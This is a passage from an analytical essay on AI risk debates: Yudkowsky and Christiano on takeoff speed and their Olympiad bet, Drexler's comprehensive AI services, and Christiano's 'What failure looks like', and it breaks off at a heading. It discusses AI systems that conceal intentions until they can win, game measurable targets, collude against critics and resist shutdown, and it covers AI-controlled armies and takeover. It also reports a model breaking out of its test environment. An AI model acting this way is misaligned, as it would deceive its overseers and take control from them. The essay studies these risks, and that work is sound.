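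The treacherous turn could also depend on a threshold. Suppose an AI can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything attacks. The improvement may have taken only hours, and the first system gave no warning. Its operators might even have taken its good behaviour as a success. This is a serious problem for the hope that gradual progress will let people catch clumsy deceivers first.

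Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered what natural selection had been optimizing. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape that could not make a nuclear reactor into one that could, although none of its ancestors had ever needed to. So some designs generalize very widely, and they can lie close to designs that do not. Christiano's forecast required AI general enough to double the economy in four years, but not so general that anyone could use it to build something far better in that time. Yudkowsky called this asking for "a specific miracle".

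The human case shows that such a leap is possible, but not that developers who test and sell each version will make it in a single step. The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's answer on evolution in detail and ends with only a small shift towards a very fast takeoff. It also points out that Christiano's slow takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts, so settling the dispute might change little in practical AI safety work.

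The two men also disagreed about several smaller arguments:

| Reason to expect a sudden takeoff | Christiano, 2018 | Yudkowsky, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could appear as a by-product of other work | People will see it coming and invest heavily | He never expected this, because AGI is easier to build on purpose |
| Understanding might "click" all at once | He did not yet understand the argument | Skills that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals also worked for building spaceships |
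| Powerful AI will spread much faster than current AI | Systems in between will take an intermediate time to spread | Most delays come from regulation and bureaucracy |
| Output will leap when the last human leaves a process | By then, people will be adding a little rather than holding everything up | This had little to do with his view |

Christiano's main answer in the debate concerned when AI would overtake human researchers. He expected AI to eventually double the productivity of the whole field of AI research, after which the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it was improving about as fast as they could improve it. If one prototype could become vastly more powerful within a day, then years earlier another could have done so within a month, and it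 would have taken off first. But he thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

Yudkowsky said he did not know how anyone would measure the speed of AI research. He imagined strange prototypes ending the world before anyone had used them for much.

### Innovation or industry

Much of the dispute is about how far one project can get ahead. Christiano expected the technology that leads to superintelligence to be at the centre of an enormous industry. He guessed that in 2021 the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the figures to rise to something like trillions. He thought that in such a crowded field, no project would find a cheap improvement that left the others far behind.

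Yudkowsky argued that major inventions often come from the edge of a field, where few people are looking. Spending on the Wright brothers' aeroplane was tiny compared with spending on transport as a whole. He thought the decisive AI system could likewise be an odd prototype outside the main line of research, even if the field received trillions of dollars. He also noted that a crowded industry can have a clear leader, as chipmaking did with the Taiwanese company TSMC.

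Christiano and Yudkowsky tested these ideas on Go, the board game at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a break in the trend. In a second published conversation, which also included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano tried to measure the break. Go programs had been improving by about 200 rating points a year. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress at the old rate. Christiano allowed for better hardware and for the fact that ratings exaggerate differences at the top. During the conversation, his estimate of how far AlphaZero was ahead of schedule rose from about five years to about ten, which he admitted was a lot bigger. On AI Impacts' scale, ten years is just enough to count as a moderate jump.

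Christiano attributed DeepMind's sudden progress in Go to low investment before then. Individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs, while DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He argued that people should not expect a similar jump in a field where companies already spend all they can. Yudkowsky worried that people can look back at any surprise and find some measure on which it looks predictable.

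Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the limit of how abrupt a new technology could plausibly be. It took years and a huge budget, and the country that built it already spent more on munitions than any other. He thought Yudkowsky expected AI to be even more abrupt. Yudkowsky agreed that he expected AGI to differ from earlier technologies, and said this was a large part of why it worried him more.

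### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction they could check before the end of the world. This was difficult because many of Yudkowsky's predictions concerned the end itself. They discussed whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before then. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

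In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question they could settle sooner, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. Under the terms explained in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if it happened, because he had given it twice the probability. If it did not happen, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it at most 84 percent.

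Christiano said a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he thought the question was a poor test of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since companies had invested little in getting computers to prove theorems. He put the probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests at only 4 percent, and said a gold medal won without solving that problem would change his mind less. One commenter believed that most people who worked in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16 percent.

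Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) by the programmer Simon Willison, said that OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

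The result is better evidence that AI progress was fast than that it came in sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the models might have missed the gold or won it without any new ability. Progress from silver to gold was gradual, since a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard the year before, but it was faster than Christiano had thought likely.

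### How the other forecasts have fared

Growth in world output has not yet accelerated. Output grew by 3 to 4 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, which is the range Christiano gave as normal in 2021 and far below 19 percent. Yudkowsky expected normal growth to continue until an AI catastrophe. But Christiano did not say that the acceleration would begin by 2025, so the figures are so far only weak evidence against him.

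Investment has gone more as Christiano expected. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now plan hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. Not all of that is for AI, and most of it buys equipment and buildings, so it can't be compared directly with his guess about research. Yudkowsky had said that trillions in AI revenue and investment before the end sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his model.

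Christiano's prediction about Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, was less accurate. In 2021 he thought Nvidia was charging about ten times what the chips would cost in a competitive market, and he predicted that competition from rivals would shrink that margin. Nvidia's revenue and profits have instead grown enormously. Nvidia is one company in one part of the industry, but Yudkowsky had asked in the debate how such a lead could last if competition worked as Christiano described.

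They also had different expectations about programming. Christiano thought that OpenAI's Codex, an early coding assistant, was not yet useful. He predicted a long series of slightly better assistants that would greatly speed up programming before the end. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should greatly surprise him.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has since measured progress on tasks of this kind. It estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has since risen to many hours.

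This looks more like Christiano's series of improving assistants than like years of useless prototypes followed by a leap. It is weaker evidence about what happens next, because a rising trend can hide small jumps, and Yudkowsky's reactor also behaves predictably until it crosses the threshold. The pace, however, leaves little time for the slow economic change that Christiano expected to see first.

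### Smooth and fast at once

AI progress can be smooth and still fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only a little lower than the one before. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

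The output-doubling test mixes how gradual a takeoff is with how fast it is. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows how AI could develop gradually and still fail the test, and Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader objection to measuring takeoff by output. If AI accounted for 1 percent of the economy and quadrupled every year while everything else grew by 3 percent, total output would rise by about 6 percent in the first year, 14 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third. In the fourth year it would more than double, after growing by only about 79 percent over the previous four years. This takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even though it involved no sudden jump.

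Christiano's forecast also depends on timing. A four-year doubling that began in January 2027 would not finish until the end of 2030. If AI made output double within a single year before then, the forecast would fail even if the systems had improved smoothly. In the 2021 debate, he said that an extreme transformation as early as 2025 would mean his forecast was wrong, because some of its assumptions would not have held.

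Smooth progress also does not settle how much of an advantage a lead gives. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, a project six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can. That gap is much smaller than the 260 to 1 in Bostrom's example, where the follower was also six months behind. This calculation assumes a constant doubling time, and the gap would widen if doubling times became shorter, as Christiano expected.

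## Superintelligence as a collection of services, 2018 to 2019

The dispute over takeoff speeds was about when superintelligence would arrive and how far ahead its builders would be. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked alongside Bostrom at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether superintelligence would be a single system. Between December 2016 and November 2018 he shared a series of documents with AI safety researchers, then published them together as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

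Drexler thought that earlier writers had modelled advanced AI too closely on the human mind, imagining a superintelligence as a more powerful individual that learns, acts and pursues goals. The AI products of the time instead did particular tasks, such as translating text, recognizing faces or steering cars, and a company that wanted a better one built a new version. In Drexler's model, which he called *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), general intelligence is a growing collection of such services. One of them develops new services, so the collection can in time perform any task, even though no single system in it can.

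In his summary of the report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Rohin Shah defined a service as an AI system that does a particular task, with limits on its results, resources and time. The definition doesn't limit the system's skill. In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander imagined a future Google Translate that easily handles multilingual puns and beats any human translator, but has no desire to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

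### Research that automates itself

Drexler thought ordinary research and development could produce the same acceleration as Bostrom's self-improving AI. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, choosing neural network structures, writing benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too.

The improvement is recursive, because better AI produces better tools for building AI, but no system has to alter itself. If a service that searches for training algorithms finds a better one, other services can use it to train the next generation, which includes a better searcher, while the old searcher stays unchanged. Drexler pointed to research from 2017 in which programs had already found improved network designs and training methods, although people still had to define what the programs searched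 through.

The remaining human work limits the pace of research. If AI makes 90 percent of the work instantaneous and people do the other 10 percent at their old speed, research runs only ten times as fast. Drexler expected people to supply the fundamental ideas for some time, but he thought partial automation deserved more attention than the distant prospect of full automation.

Drexler's case against the self-improving agent starts from the order of events in the takeover story, where an AI becomes good at improving AI before it becomes able to seize the world. Its developers therefore have a powerful tool for building AI while the system is still too weak to threaten them. They could build this tool into an opaque agent that modifies itself, or use it to speed up their existing research, where they can inspect and test each part. He thought the second option was easier and at least as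 useful.

Drexler also denied that human oversight would have to slow research down, because people can set its aims and watch for danger without taking part in each step, which would cause delays. Basic research produces algorithms and components, which have no direct effect on the world until someone builds an application with them. His argument assumes that overseers can judge inventions that arrive faster than anyone can study them. He answered that other AI services would help.

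A world of services could still change very quickly. Drexler estimated that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second probably matched or exceeded the human brain in raw processing power. A speech recognition system of the time needed about a millionth of such a machine's capacity. If recognizing speech takes about a thousandth of the brain's capacity, the whole machine is equivalent to about a thousand brains. His other comparisons put it at ten brains or more. On these estimates, the hardware for superintelligence already existed and only the software was missing, which is the hardware overhang that Sotala described.

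### A translation service from order to upgrade

Drexler listed the tasks involved in developing a new service. If a hospital wanted to translate patient records from Hungarian into English, they might look like this:

1. A consulting service reads the request and asks questions, such as whether doctors will rely on the translations in emergencies.
2. A model that predicts human approval and disapproval flags likely concerns, such as patients' privacy.
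3. Several design services propose competing systems, using existing components where they can.
4. A training service fits the chosen design to pairs of matching Hungarian and English texts.
5. Critic services search for mistranslated doses and other faults, and hospital staff decide whether the result is good enough.
6. After release, a monitoring service collects errors and corrections from everyone who uses the translator. A development service then trains an upgraded version and tests it before it replaces the old one.

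The translator does not have to learn while it works, so each released version can be a fixed piece of software. If a thousand hospitals use it, the developers gather experience a thousand times as fast as from one, and every hospital benefits from the next upgrade.

The finished translation system takes in text and outputs text. It might need extensive knowledge of medicine, law and Hungarian history, but it uses this knowledge only to translate. Drexler concluded that a system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals. Nobody has to write a formal definition of translation, because the training texts, the scoring method and the limits on computing power define the task in practice.

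Drexler pointed out that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, also covers modest goals. A superintelligent system whose only goal was to translate one page and stop would gain nothing from gathering resources or protecting itself. He also expected optimization to narrow a system's abilities, just as a car optimized for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalize wasted computation, he argued, a component will have no spare computation for planning to take over the world.

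Shah thought this missed part of the worry about agents trained by reward. Some of these agents keep learning or planning after release, so they may not be as fixed as Drexler's translator. He also remained concerned that training could produce a system that searches internally for ways to achieve goals its developers had not intended.

### Why the services might not collude

If many superintelligent services exist, they might cooperate against their users. Drexler thought developers could prevent this by using many different systems that see only their own part of a problem and keep no memory of earlier cases. Collusion is easier for a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and know a lot about their shared situation.

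Drexler proposed that several systems should suggest answers to a question while a varied group of critics looks for flaws, so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. If each of 20 critics has a 90 percent chance of joining a conspiracy and they choose independently, the chance that all 20 join is about 12 percent. If the critics are copies with the same hidden flaw, the chance is still 90 percent. Adding more critics therefore does little for safety unless they differ from one another.

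The strongest objection Drexler considered was that superintelligent systems could deduce one another's existence and cooperate without communicating. He answered that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were unlike them, including judges and competitors with opposing goals. They would then recognize that joining together to deceive people was risky or impossible.

### A hostile agent in a prepared world

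Bostrom had described six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler used "supercapability" for an ability that is merely enormous by present standards. An AI that can break into any computer system of 2019 has a supercapability, but it doesn't have a hacking superpower if equally capable services have already secured the world's computers.

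Drexler agreed that somebody could use advanced services to build the kind of self-modifying agent Bostrom feared, and he thought somebody probably would unless others prevented it. He hoped the world would be ready before such an agent appeared. In simulated contests, some services would invent attacks while others, given far more resources, would design defences. People would then build the defences before any hostile agent existed. Surveillance would limit what an untrusted actor could physically do without being noticed, and the security services would act against threats. Drexler thought such a world could be stable even if it contained superintelligent agents with hostile values.

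All of this requires a period in which nobody opposes the preparations. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why there would be such a period, since somebody could assemble an agent from existing services, or hire services to design one, as soon as the services were good enough. Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that ordinary policing should then be enough, and Drexler would have had no reason to plan a special defence.

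Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected general agents to need conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. Dai doubted this, because someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans and give both access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler would not count the result as a general agent, because nobody had trained the combination towards one long-term goal and people could still read its plans before approving them. But Dai had already suggested that a builder in a hurry might remove the approval step.

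Another participant, Peter McCluskey, noted that the argument depends on fairly responsible organizations having comprehensive services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. He found this plausible, but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Drexler gave good reasons to think that strong services could come before strong agents, but much less reason to think that the gap would be long enough to build a worldwide defence.

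### Would agents outcompete services?

Shah expected services to come first, but thought that with enough data and computing power, an integrated agent would outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had already found that a single network trained on a whole task usually outperformed a system assembled from separate parts. Drexler replied by email that integrated agents only seem simpler and more efficient because people imagine them as closed boxes. He argued that an agent that can do everything still needs some mechanism for each thing it does, and for coordinating them all.

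One of Drexler's own examples gives some support to Shah. Google had trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, using no more parameters than it had used for one pair, and the network performed almost as well as the best single-pair systems.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made a more general case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only calculates, and a person approves and carries out every action. Gwern argued that such tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, which act on their own and learn how to learn. Alexander similarly suggested that an AI that decided for itself where to look, which books to read and which part of a problem to try first, as people do, might eventually outperform one that did not.

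Alexander also asked how services would handle tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. Drexler agreed that people would want AI that had broad knowledge and could learn as it worked, but he thought such AI could still be a service. Alexander was not sure, because if developers trained such a system in a simulated world, much as evolution produced humans, it might acquire an agent's drives before anyone noticed.

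Another route starts with a planning tool. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best way to reach a goal will consider all its owner's resources, including itself, so the best plan may be to let the tool act as an agent.

This dispute is partly about words. Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, and not just systems that give advice. He also accepted that competition would push people to give AI control of fast decisions in trading and missile defence. Gwern's argument is stronger against a rule that humans must approve every action than against Drexler's model. But it suggests that companies will keep loosening the limits on AI's tasks whenever that is profitable.

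Drexler did not think competition would force people to give up strategic decisions. These are usually less urgent, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. To discourage manipulation, developers could score an adviser on how well its plan would work assuming the client adopts it. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points if adopted. If the adviser is scored on actual results, persuasion that raises the chance of adoption from 50 to 90 percent also raises its expected score from 50 to 90. If it is scored on results given adoption, its expected score is 100 either way, so it gains nothing from persuasion.

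This addresses one reason an adviser might manipulate people, but it does less to address the problem at the company Sotala imagined, where nobody dares to overrule an AI whose advice has never been wrong. Drexler suggested that leaders in a hurry could glance at a list of good options and choose by instinct. They would keep their formal authority, but the AI would already have made most of the decision by writing the list.

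### How services could merge, and what people could do with them

Services could also become an agent gradually. A commenter on Shah's summary gave the example of a language service used by separate services for translation, text classification and spelling correction. Each sends its errors back to improve the shared service, and over time they all become parts of a single trained system. Shah largely agreed, and added that the signals passing between the parts would become harder for people to interpret.

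Drexler argued that a group of rational agents need not act like one agent with one goal, since its members can compete or criticize one another. But he saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he warned that combinations of services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, just as evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler organisms. He thought autonomous corporations that used broad knowledge to maximize profit without constraint could create enormous risks. Christiano soon based one of his scenarios on systems that seek influence within such an economy.

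Drexler worried more about people misusing AI services than about AI systems rebelling. Criminals and hostile armies could use the services, and companies could sell products that harm the people who enjoy them. For example, XiaoIce, a chatbot of the time, was trained partly to make conversations last as long as possible. Competition among AI advisers could similarly favour the most appealing advice over the best. Drexler hoped that AI would help people detect and resist such abuses, but he admitted that some of the problems they raised might have no solution.

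Dai thought the word "misuse" made the problem look too small. Rapid change could lead well-meaning people into bad decisions, and he wanted designers to treat people and the AI as one system. Shah was more hopeful, because developers could build services that looked for people's blind spots or predicted how disruptive an invention would be. Dai doubted that a narrow service could foresee the effects of something truly new. A system general enough to do so might arrive only after AI had produced many dangerous technologies.

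### Language models and teams of agents

In 2023, after four years of rapid progress in large language models, Drexler reviewed his report. He thought his general model still described AI development quite well, but he had not foreseen language models. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions.

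Drexler thought this weakened but did not disprove his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated than a collection of services. General agents now looked easier to build than he had supposed, and he expected people to build them even though services had made such agents less valuable. Language models have no fixed goals of their own, but they can act like an agent that does, including a dangerous one. He still expected the main threat to come from people who were careless, malicious or hungry for power.

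Some developments favored Drexler's view. Language models could already predict what people would approve of, as he had hoped. They had also learned a great deal about the world from text, without having to pursue goals in it, and developers could adapt them to limited tasks with further training or written instructions.

AI in 2026 fits Drexler's account of research better than his account of products. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Engineers there spend more of their time setting tasks and reviewing results, as Drexler predicted. Improvements still reach users mainly as new models that a company has trained and tested, and no single agent has driven progress by rewriting itself.

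AI products have become more like the agents Drexler thought unnecessary. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says this is because users want agents and building them makes business sense. It also reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Agents now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, with far less guidance than Drexler's hospital translator would have had.

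Teams of agents divide up work and check one another's results, much as Drexler's proposers and critics were meant to do. But many teams consist of copies of one general model with different instructions. Drexler said that a shared origin, among other conditions, would make collusion easier. One flaw can also affect both the workers and their critics. Since the same models provide both the services and the agents, the world has had little of the delay that his plan for a prepared defence required.

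### Who could hold a decisive advantage

In Drexler's model, a single service is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because its job is limited and other systems are similarly strong. The company or government that owns the services could gain one. Drexler wrote that automated AI research might open a large gap between the first and second competitors, and that a lead in technology, strategy or hacking could then be decisive. Steeply accelerating progress would make this more likely, especially if the leader kept its best tools to itself.

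It could also belong to whoever directs the worldwide security services. Drexler wanted these services to be far stronger than any hostile agent. An institution that commanded them could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, which is close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Drexler intended the services to be impartial and purely defensive, and he thought an attempt to take over the world would provoke powerful opponents to strike first. He did not specify what laws or institutions would keep the services impartial.

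Together, the services would be far more capable than people without AI. Drexler did not think this would give them power over humanity, because they would have no common purpose and leaders would be unwilling to give up their authority. But if competition eroded that authority, AI systems could gain an advantage over humanity without any one of them having a decisive advantage over the others.

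## Christiano's two stories of gradual failure, 2019

Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds explained why AI might improve gradually, but not how gradual improvement could end in catastrophe. He addressed that in March 2019 in *What failure looks like*, which tells two stories. In the first, "going out with a whimper", people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second, "going out with a bang", many AI systems that have behaved well for years stop doing what people want at about the same time. Christiano thought failure would probably look more like these stories than what he called the stereotyped image of the disaster, in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

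Both stories assume that people fail to solve the alignment problem, which Christiano called *intent alignment*. He thought people would more likely than not solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. The stories also assume that AI has spread widely through the economy, which becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. With a fast enough takeoff, he wrote, he would expect something closer to the image of catastrophe he had rejected. The basic problems would be the same, but they would arise inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

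### Getting what people can measure

The first story starts from the limits of trial and error. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because nobody can test that advice many times and count the successes, so the helper has to understand why it is good. Machine learning can search enormous numbers of strategies for those that score well, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure quickly and how well they can pursue other goals.

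Law enforcement is one of his examples. Suppose a city gives most of its police work to AI systems and judges them by the number of reported crimes. The city has 10,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 60 percent of them, or 6,000. If the systems prevent a third of the burglaries, reports fall to 4,000. If they instead make the reporting form so tedious that only 40 percent of victims finish it, reports also fall to 4,000, at much lower cost.

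In the LessWrong discussion of *What failure looks like*, the commenter Donald Hobson gave longer crime-report forms as an example of a trick people would quickly see through and correct. Christiano also expected such corrections to work for a while. The city could simplify the form and start surveying residents about how safe they feel. But the police could then raise their survey score by hiding their failures and reassuring residents. Christiano expected that an automated force would eventually suppress complaints and coerce and manipulate citizens.

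At some point the police systems become too complicated for the city's staff to check. The city then needs AI auditors, which it must also choose by some measurable result, such as whether the council finds their reports useful. The same thing happens in business and politics. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and laws give voters the impression that someone is dealing with their problems. Anyone who attempts a large reform eventually meets resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal that the reform would obstruct.

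Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. In his scenario, people would really get richer for a while. Many would sense that something was wrong, but popular movements for reform would not know what to target. A country that held back its AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the purposes of AI systems were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

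Several readers found much of this familiar. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it was a forecast or a description of current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organizations also pursue what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. Christiano answered that machine learning is largely a way of trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI did not have to be better at measurable goals than at others. Rohin Shah was more optimistic because AI could also improve human reasoning. He somewhat expected people to solve the problems of the first story without a special effort.

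The story therefore depends on AI helping institutions meet their targets faster than it helps people understand those institutions. If it helps with both equally quickly, the city can keep correcting its police. Christiano gave a reason to expect faster progress on the targets, which is that measurable goals are easier to train for, but he had no estimate of how large the difference would be.

### How training could select for influence

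In the second story, some AI systems are *influence-seeking systems*, which try to expand their own power and perform well in training only because that helps them do so. Christiano compared them to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

Developers might test two candidates for the city's police system. One aims to reduce crime. The other aims to gain a larger budget, more computing power and wider authority, and it understands that it will get none of these unless it does well in the tests. Both reduce crime during testing, so their scores give the developers no reason to prefer the first.

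Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek it, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. On the other hand, developers train a system by making many small changes to versions that already work. If it does roughly the right thing early on, crude attempts to gain influence might only lower its score. But once the system is more sophisticated, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve its performance as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid it.

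One commenter, John Maxwell, was puzzled by this and cited the boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points. He argued that if seeking influence were such a good way to score points, the boat should have finished the race properly to persuade its developers to leave it running. Christiano replied that his main worry was that influence-seeking would arise inside a system partly by chance, and that training would then preserve it because it performed well. He was less worried about a system being given a goal and working out that influence would help.

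Once such systems exist, they are hard to remove. If the city gives more responsibility to police systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain it. Inspectors can catch an impostor only if they know something it does not, or can outthink it. When human inspectors can no longer do either, the city needs AI inspectors, whose developers face the same problem in training them.

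Christiano doubted that dividing the work among many systems, as Drexler had recently proposed, would be enough. Avoiding a single end-to-end training process might help at first, because people could follow the reasoning better. But if influence-seeking systems appeared anyway, he thought a complicated economy with many interacting parts would give them more opportunities. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, suggested that scheming might require extra computation, so developers could discourage it by penalizing waste. This suggestion is similar to Drexler's argument about spare computation, and it fails if a system gains more from a little scheming than it loses.

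### The correlated failure

At first, an influence-seeking police force does its job well. It solves crimes, and the city gives it more to do. Occasionally a system fails badly. In one case, inspectors discover that a precinct's software has been falsifying records, and when they try to shut it down, it seizes resources and defends itself. The city replaces the software and tightens its inspections.

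Christiano saw a danger even in this success. Reducing society's dependence on AI would require large sacrifices, and people might not make them until they had seen a serious failure. If they became good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one.

Years later, the city has few human officers left, and the courts, the power grid and the army also depend on AI. Society could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems stop doing what humans want at about the same time. According to Christiano, influence-seeking systems now have more incentive to increase what they will control after a breakdown than to keep the trust of existing institutions.

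Under Shulman's rule for when an AI attacks, which Sotala used, this could happen without any change in the police system. Suppose the system revolts only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. On an ordinary day, the army would almost certainly crush a revolt, so the chance is 2 percent. During a war in which the army's own systems are failing, the chance might be 70 percent, and the police system would revolt.

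Christiano thought the catastrophe would probably begin during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems would fail simply because conditions had become too different from those in their training. Their failures would make the crisis worse and push other systems further from familiar conditions. Frightened people would also make mistakes. This might look like any other breakdown of a complicated society, or like a war in which many people sided with the AI systems. But afterwards, humans would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

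The story could also play out without a visible disaster. Christiano imagined military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens. In the city, the mayor might order the police systems to shut down, but they keep running. When she asks the army to intervene, its systems don't respond either. She still has her legal authority, but she can no longer get anyone with power to act on it.

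This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, with many systems instead of one. The commenter Zack Davis described it as a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal across society, and Daniel Kokotajlo also thought it matched Bostrom's sequence fairly closely.

### Who controls the armies

In the LessWrong discussion, Carl Shulman argued that Christiano's phrasing in this and similar posts misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize the world in his scenarios. By then, he wrote, every army worth anything would be robotic. AI systems would control that military power or build their own, take what humanity owned, and be too strong for even a united humanity to resist.

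Shulman cited a Vox article about the essay as evidence. Its writer said that the first story did not exactly envision human extinction, and described the second as a breakdown of society in which persuasive machines go on giving people advice. The writer took "influence" to mean social influence, of the kind a company founder needs with investors and engineers. Shulman pointed out that Christiano meant something more like natural selection. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, and this brings them into conflict with humans whenever they could gain from conflict.

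Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken and partly blamed his own use of the word "influence", by which he meant things like control of the military. He also accepted that "lots of obvious destruction", his description of the second story's ending, was an understatement. He still considered the ignored military order an accurate picture.

Christiano disagreed with Shulman about when the failure would happen. He expected it before AI systems could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing "a clean war". The leaders of a coup can take over a country without being strong enough to fight its whole population. He also worried that talk of a united humanity would make unity look like a solution, when it could only delay the problem while AI kept getting stronger. Shulman granted that AI could act earlier against a divided world, but replied that AI ends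 up with the means of coercive force either way, and that people need to hear this to understand how the scenario ends.

This exchange shows that Christiano had kept much of the older argument. In his second story, no single AI needs an advantage over its rivals, but AI systems together gain one over humanity. When they turn against humanity, this advantage can be smaller than the one Shulman described, because people are divided and depend on AI for electricity, policing and defence. Afterwards, it has to be large enough to stop people from taking back control.

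The first story was harder to fit into this picture. Christiano did not think robot armies were a short-term concern there. He believed developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose results looked acceptable to people on video. Once things had gone wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the real problem would be too complicated for people to understand. Shulman reminded him that he had earlier warned that an AI trained this way might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of doing so would leave hints at intermediate stages, which a weaker AI could recognize, so he expected this defence to work until quite late. He returned to the subject in a 2021 story.

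But Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow the first story too, perhaps about a year later, because technology would by then be advancing so quickly. He had focused on the period before the takeover because it contained the last chances to prevent disaster, though it might seem very short to an onlooker. If AI is building structures around the Sun in 2050, he wrote, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. The most misleading part, he said, was the last sentence of the first story, in which human values survive as a minor force while civilization spreads through the stars.

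Shulman doubted that a partial loss of control could last long. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, but if they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost everything. He could imagine one stable mixture, in which AI systems took over the United States and China without gaining a decisive advantage over everyone, while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control.

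Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, thought AI would not need an army because it could take control mainly by persuasion, and that most of the violence might be between humans. A weaker form of Shulman's point still holds, since whoever can persuade the soldiers also controls the force.

### Why the systems would turn together

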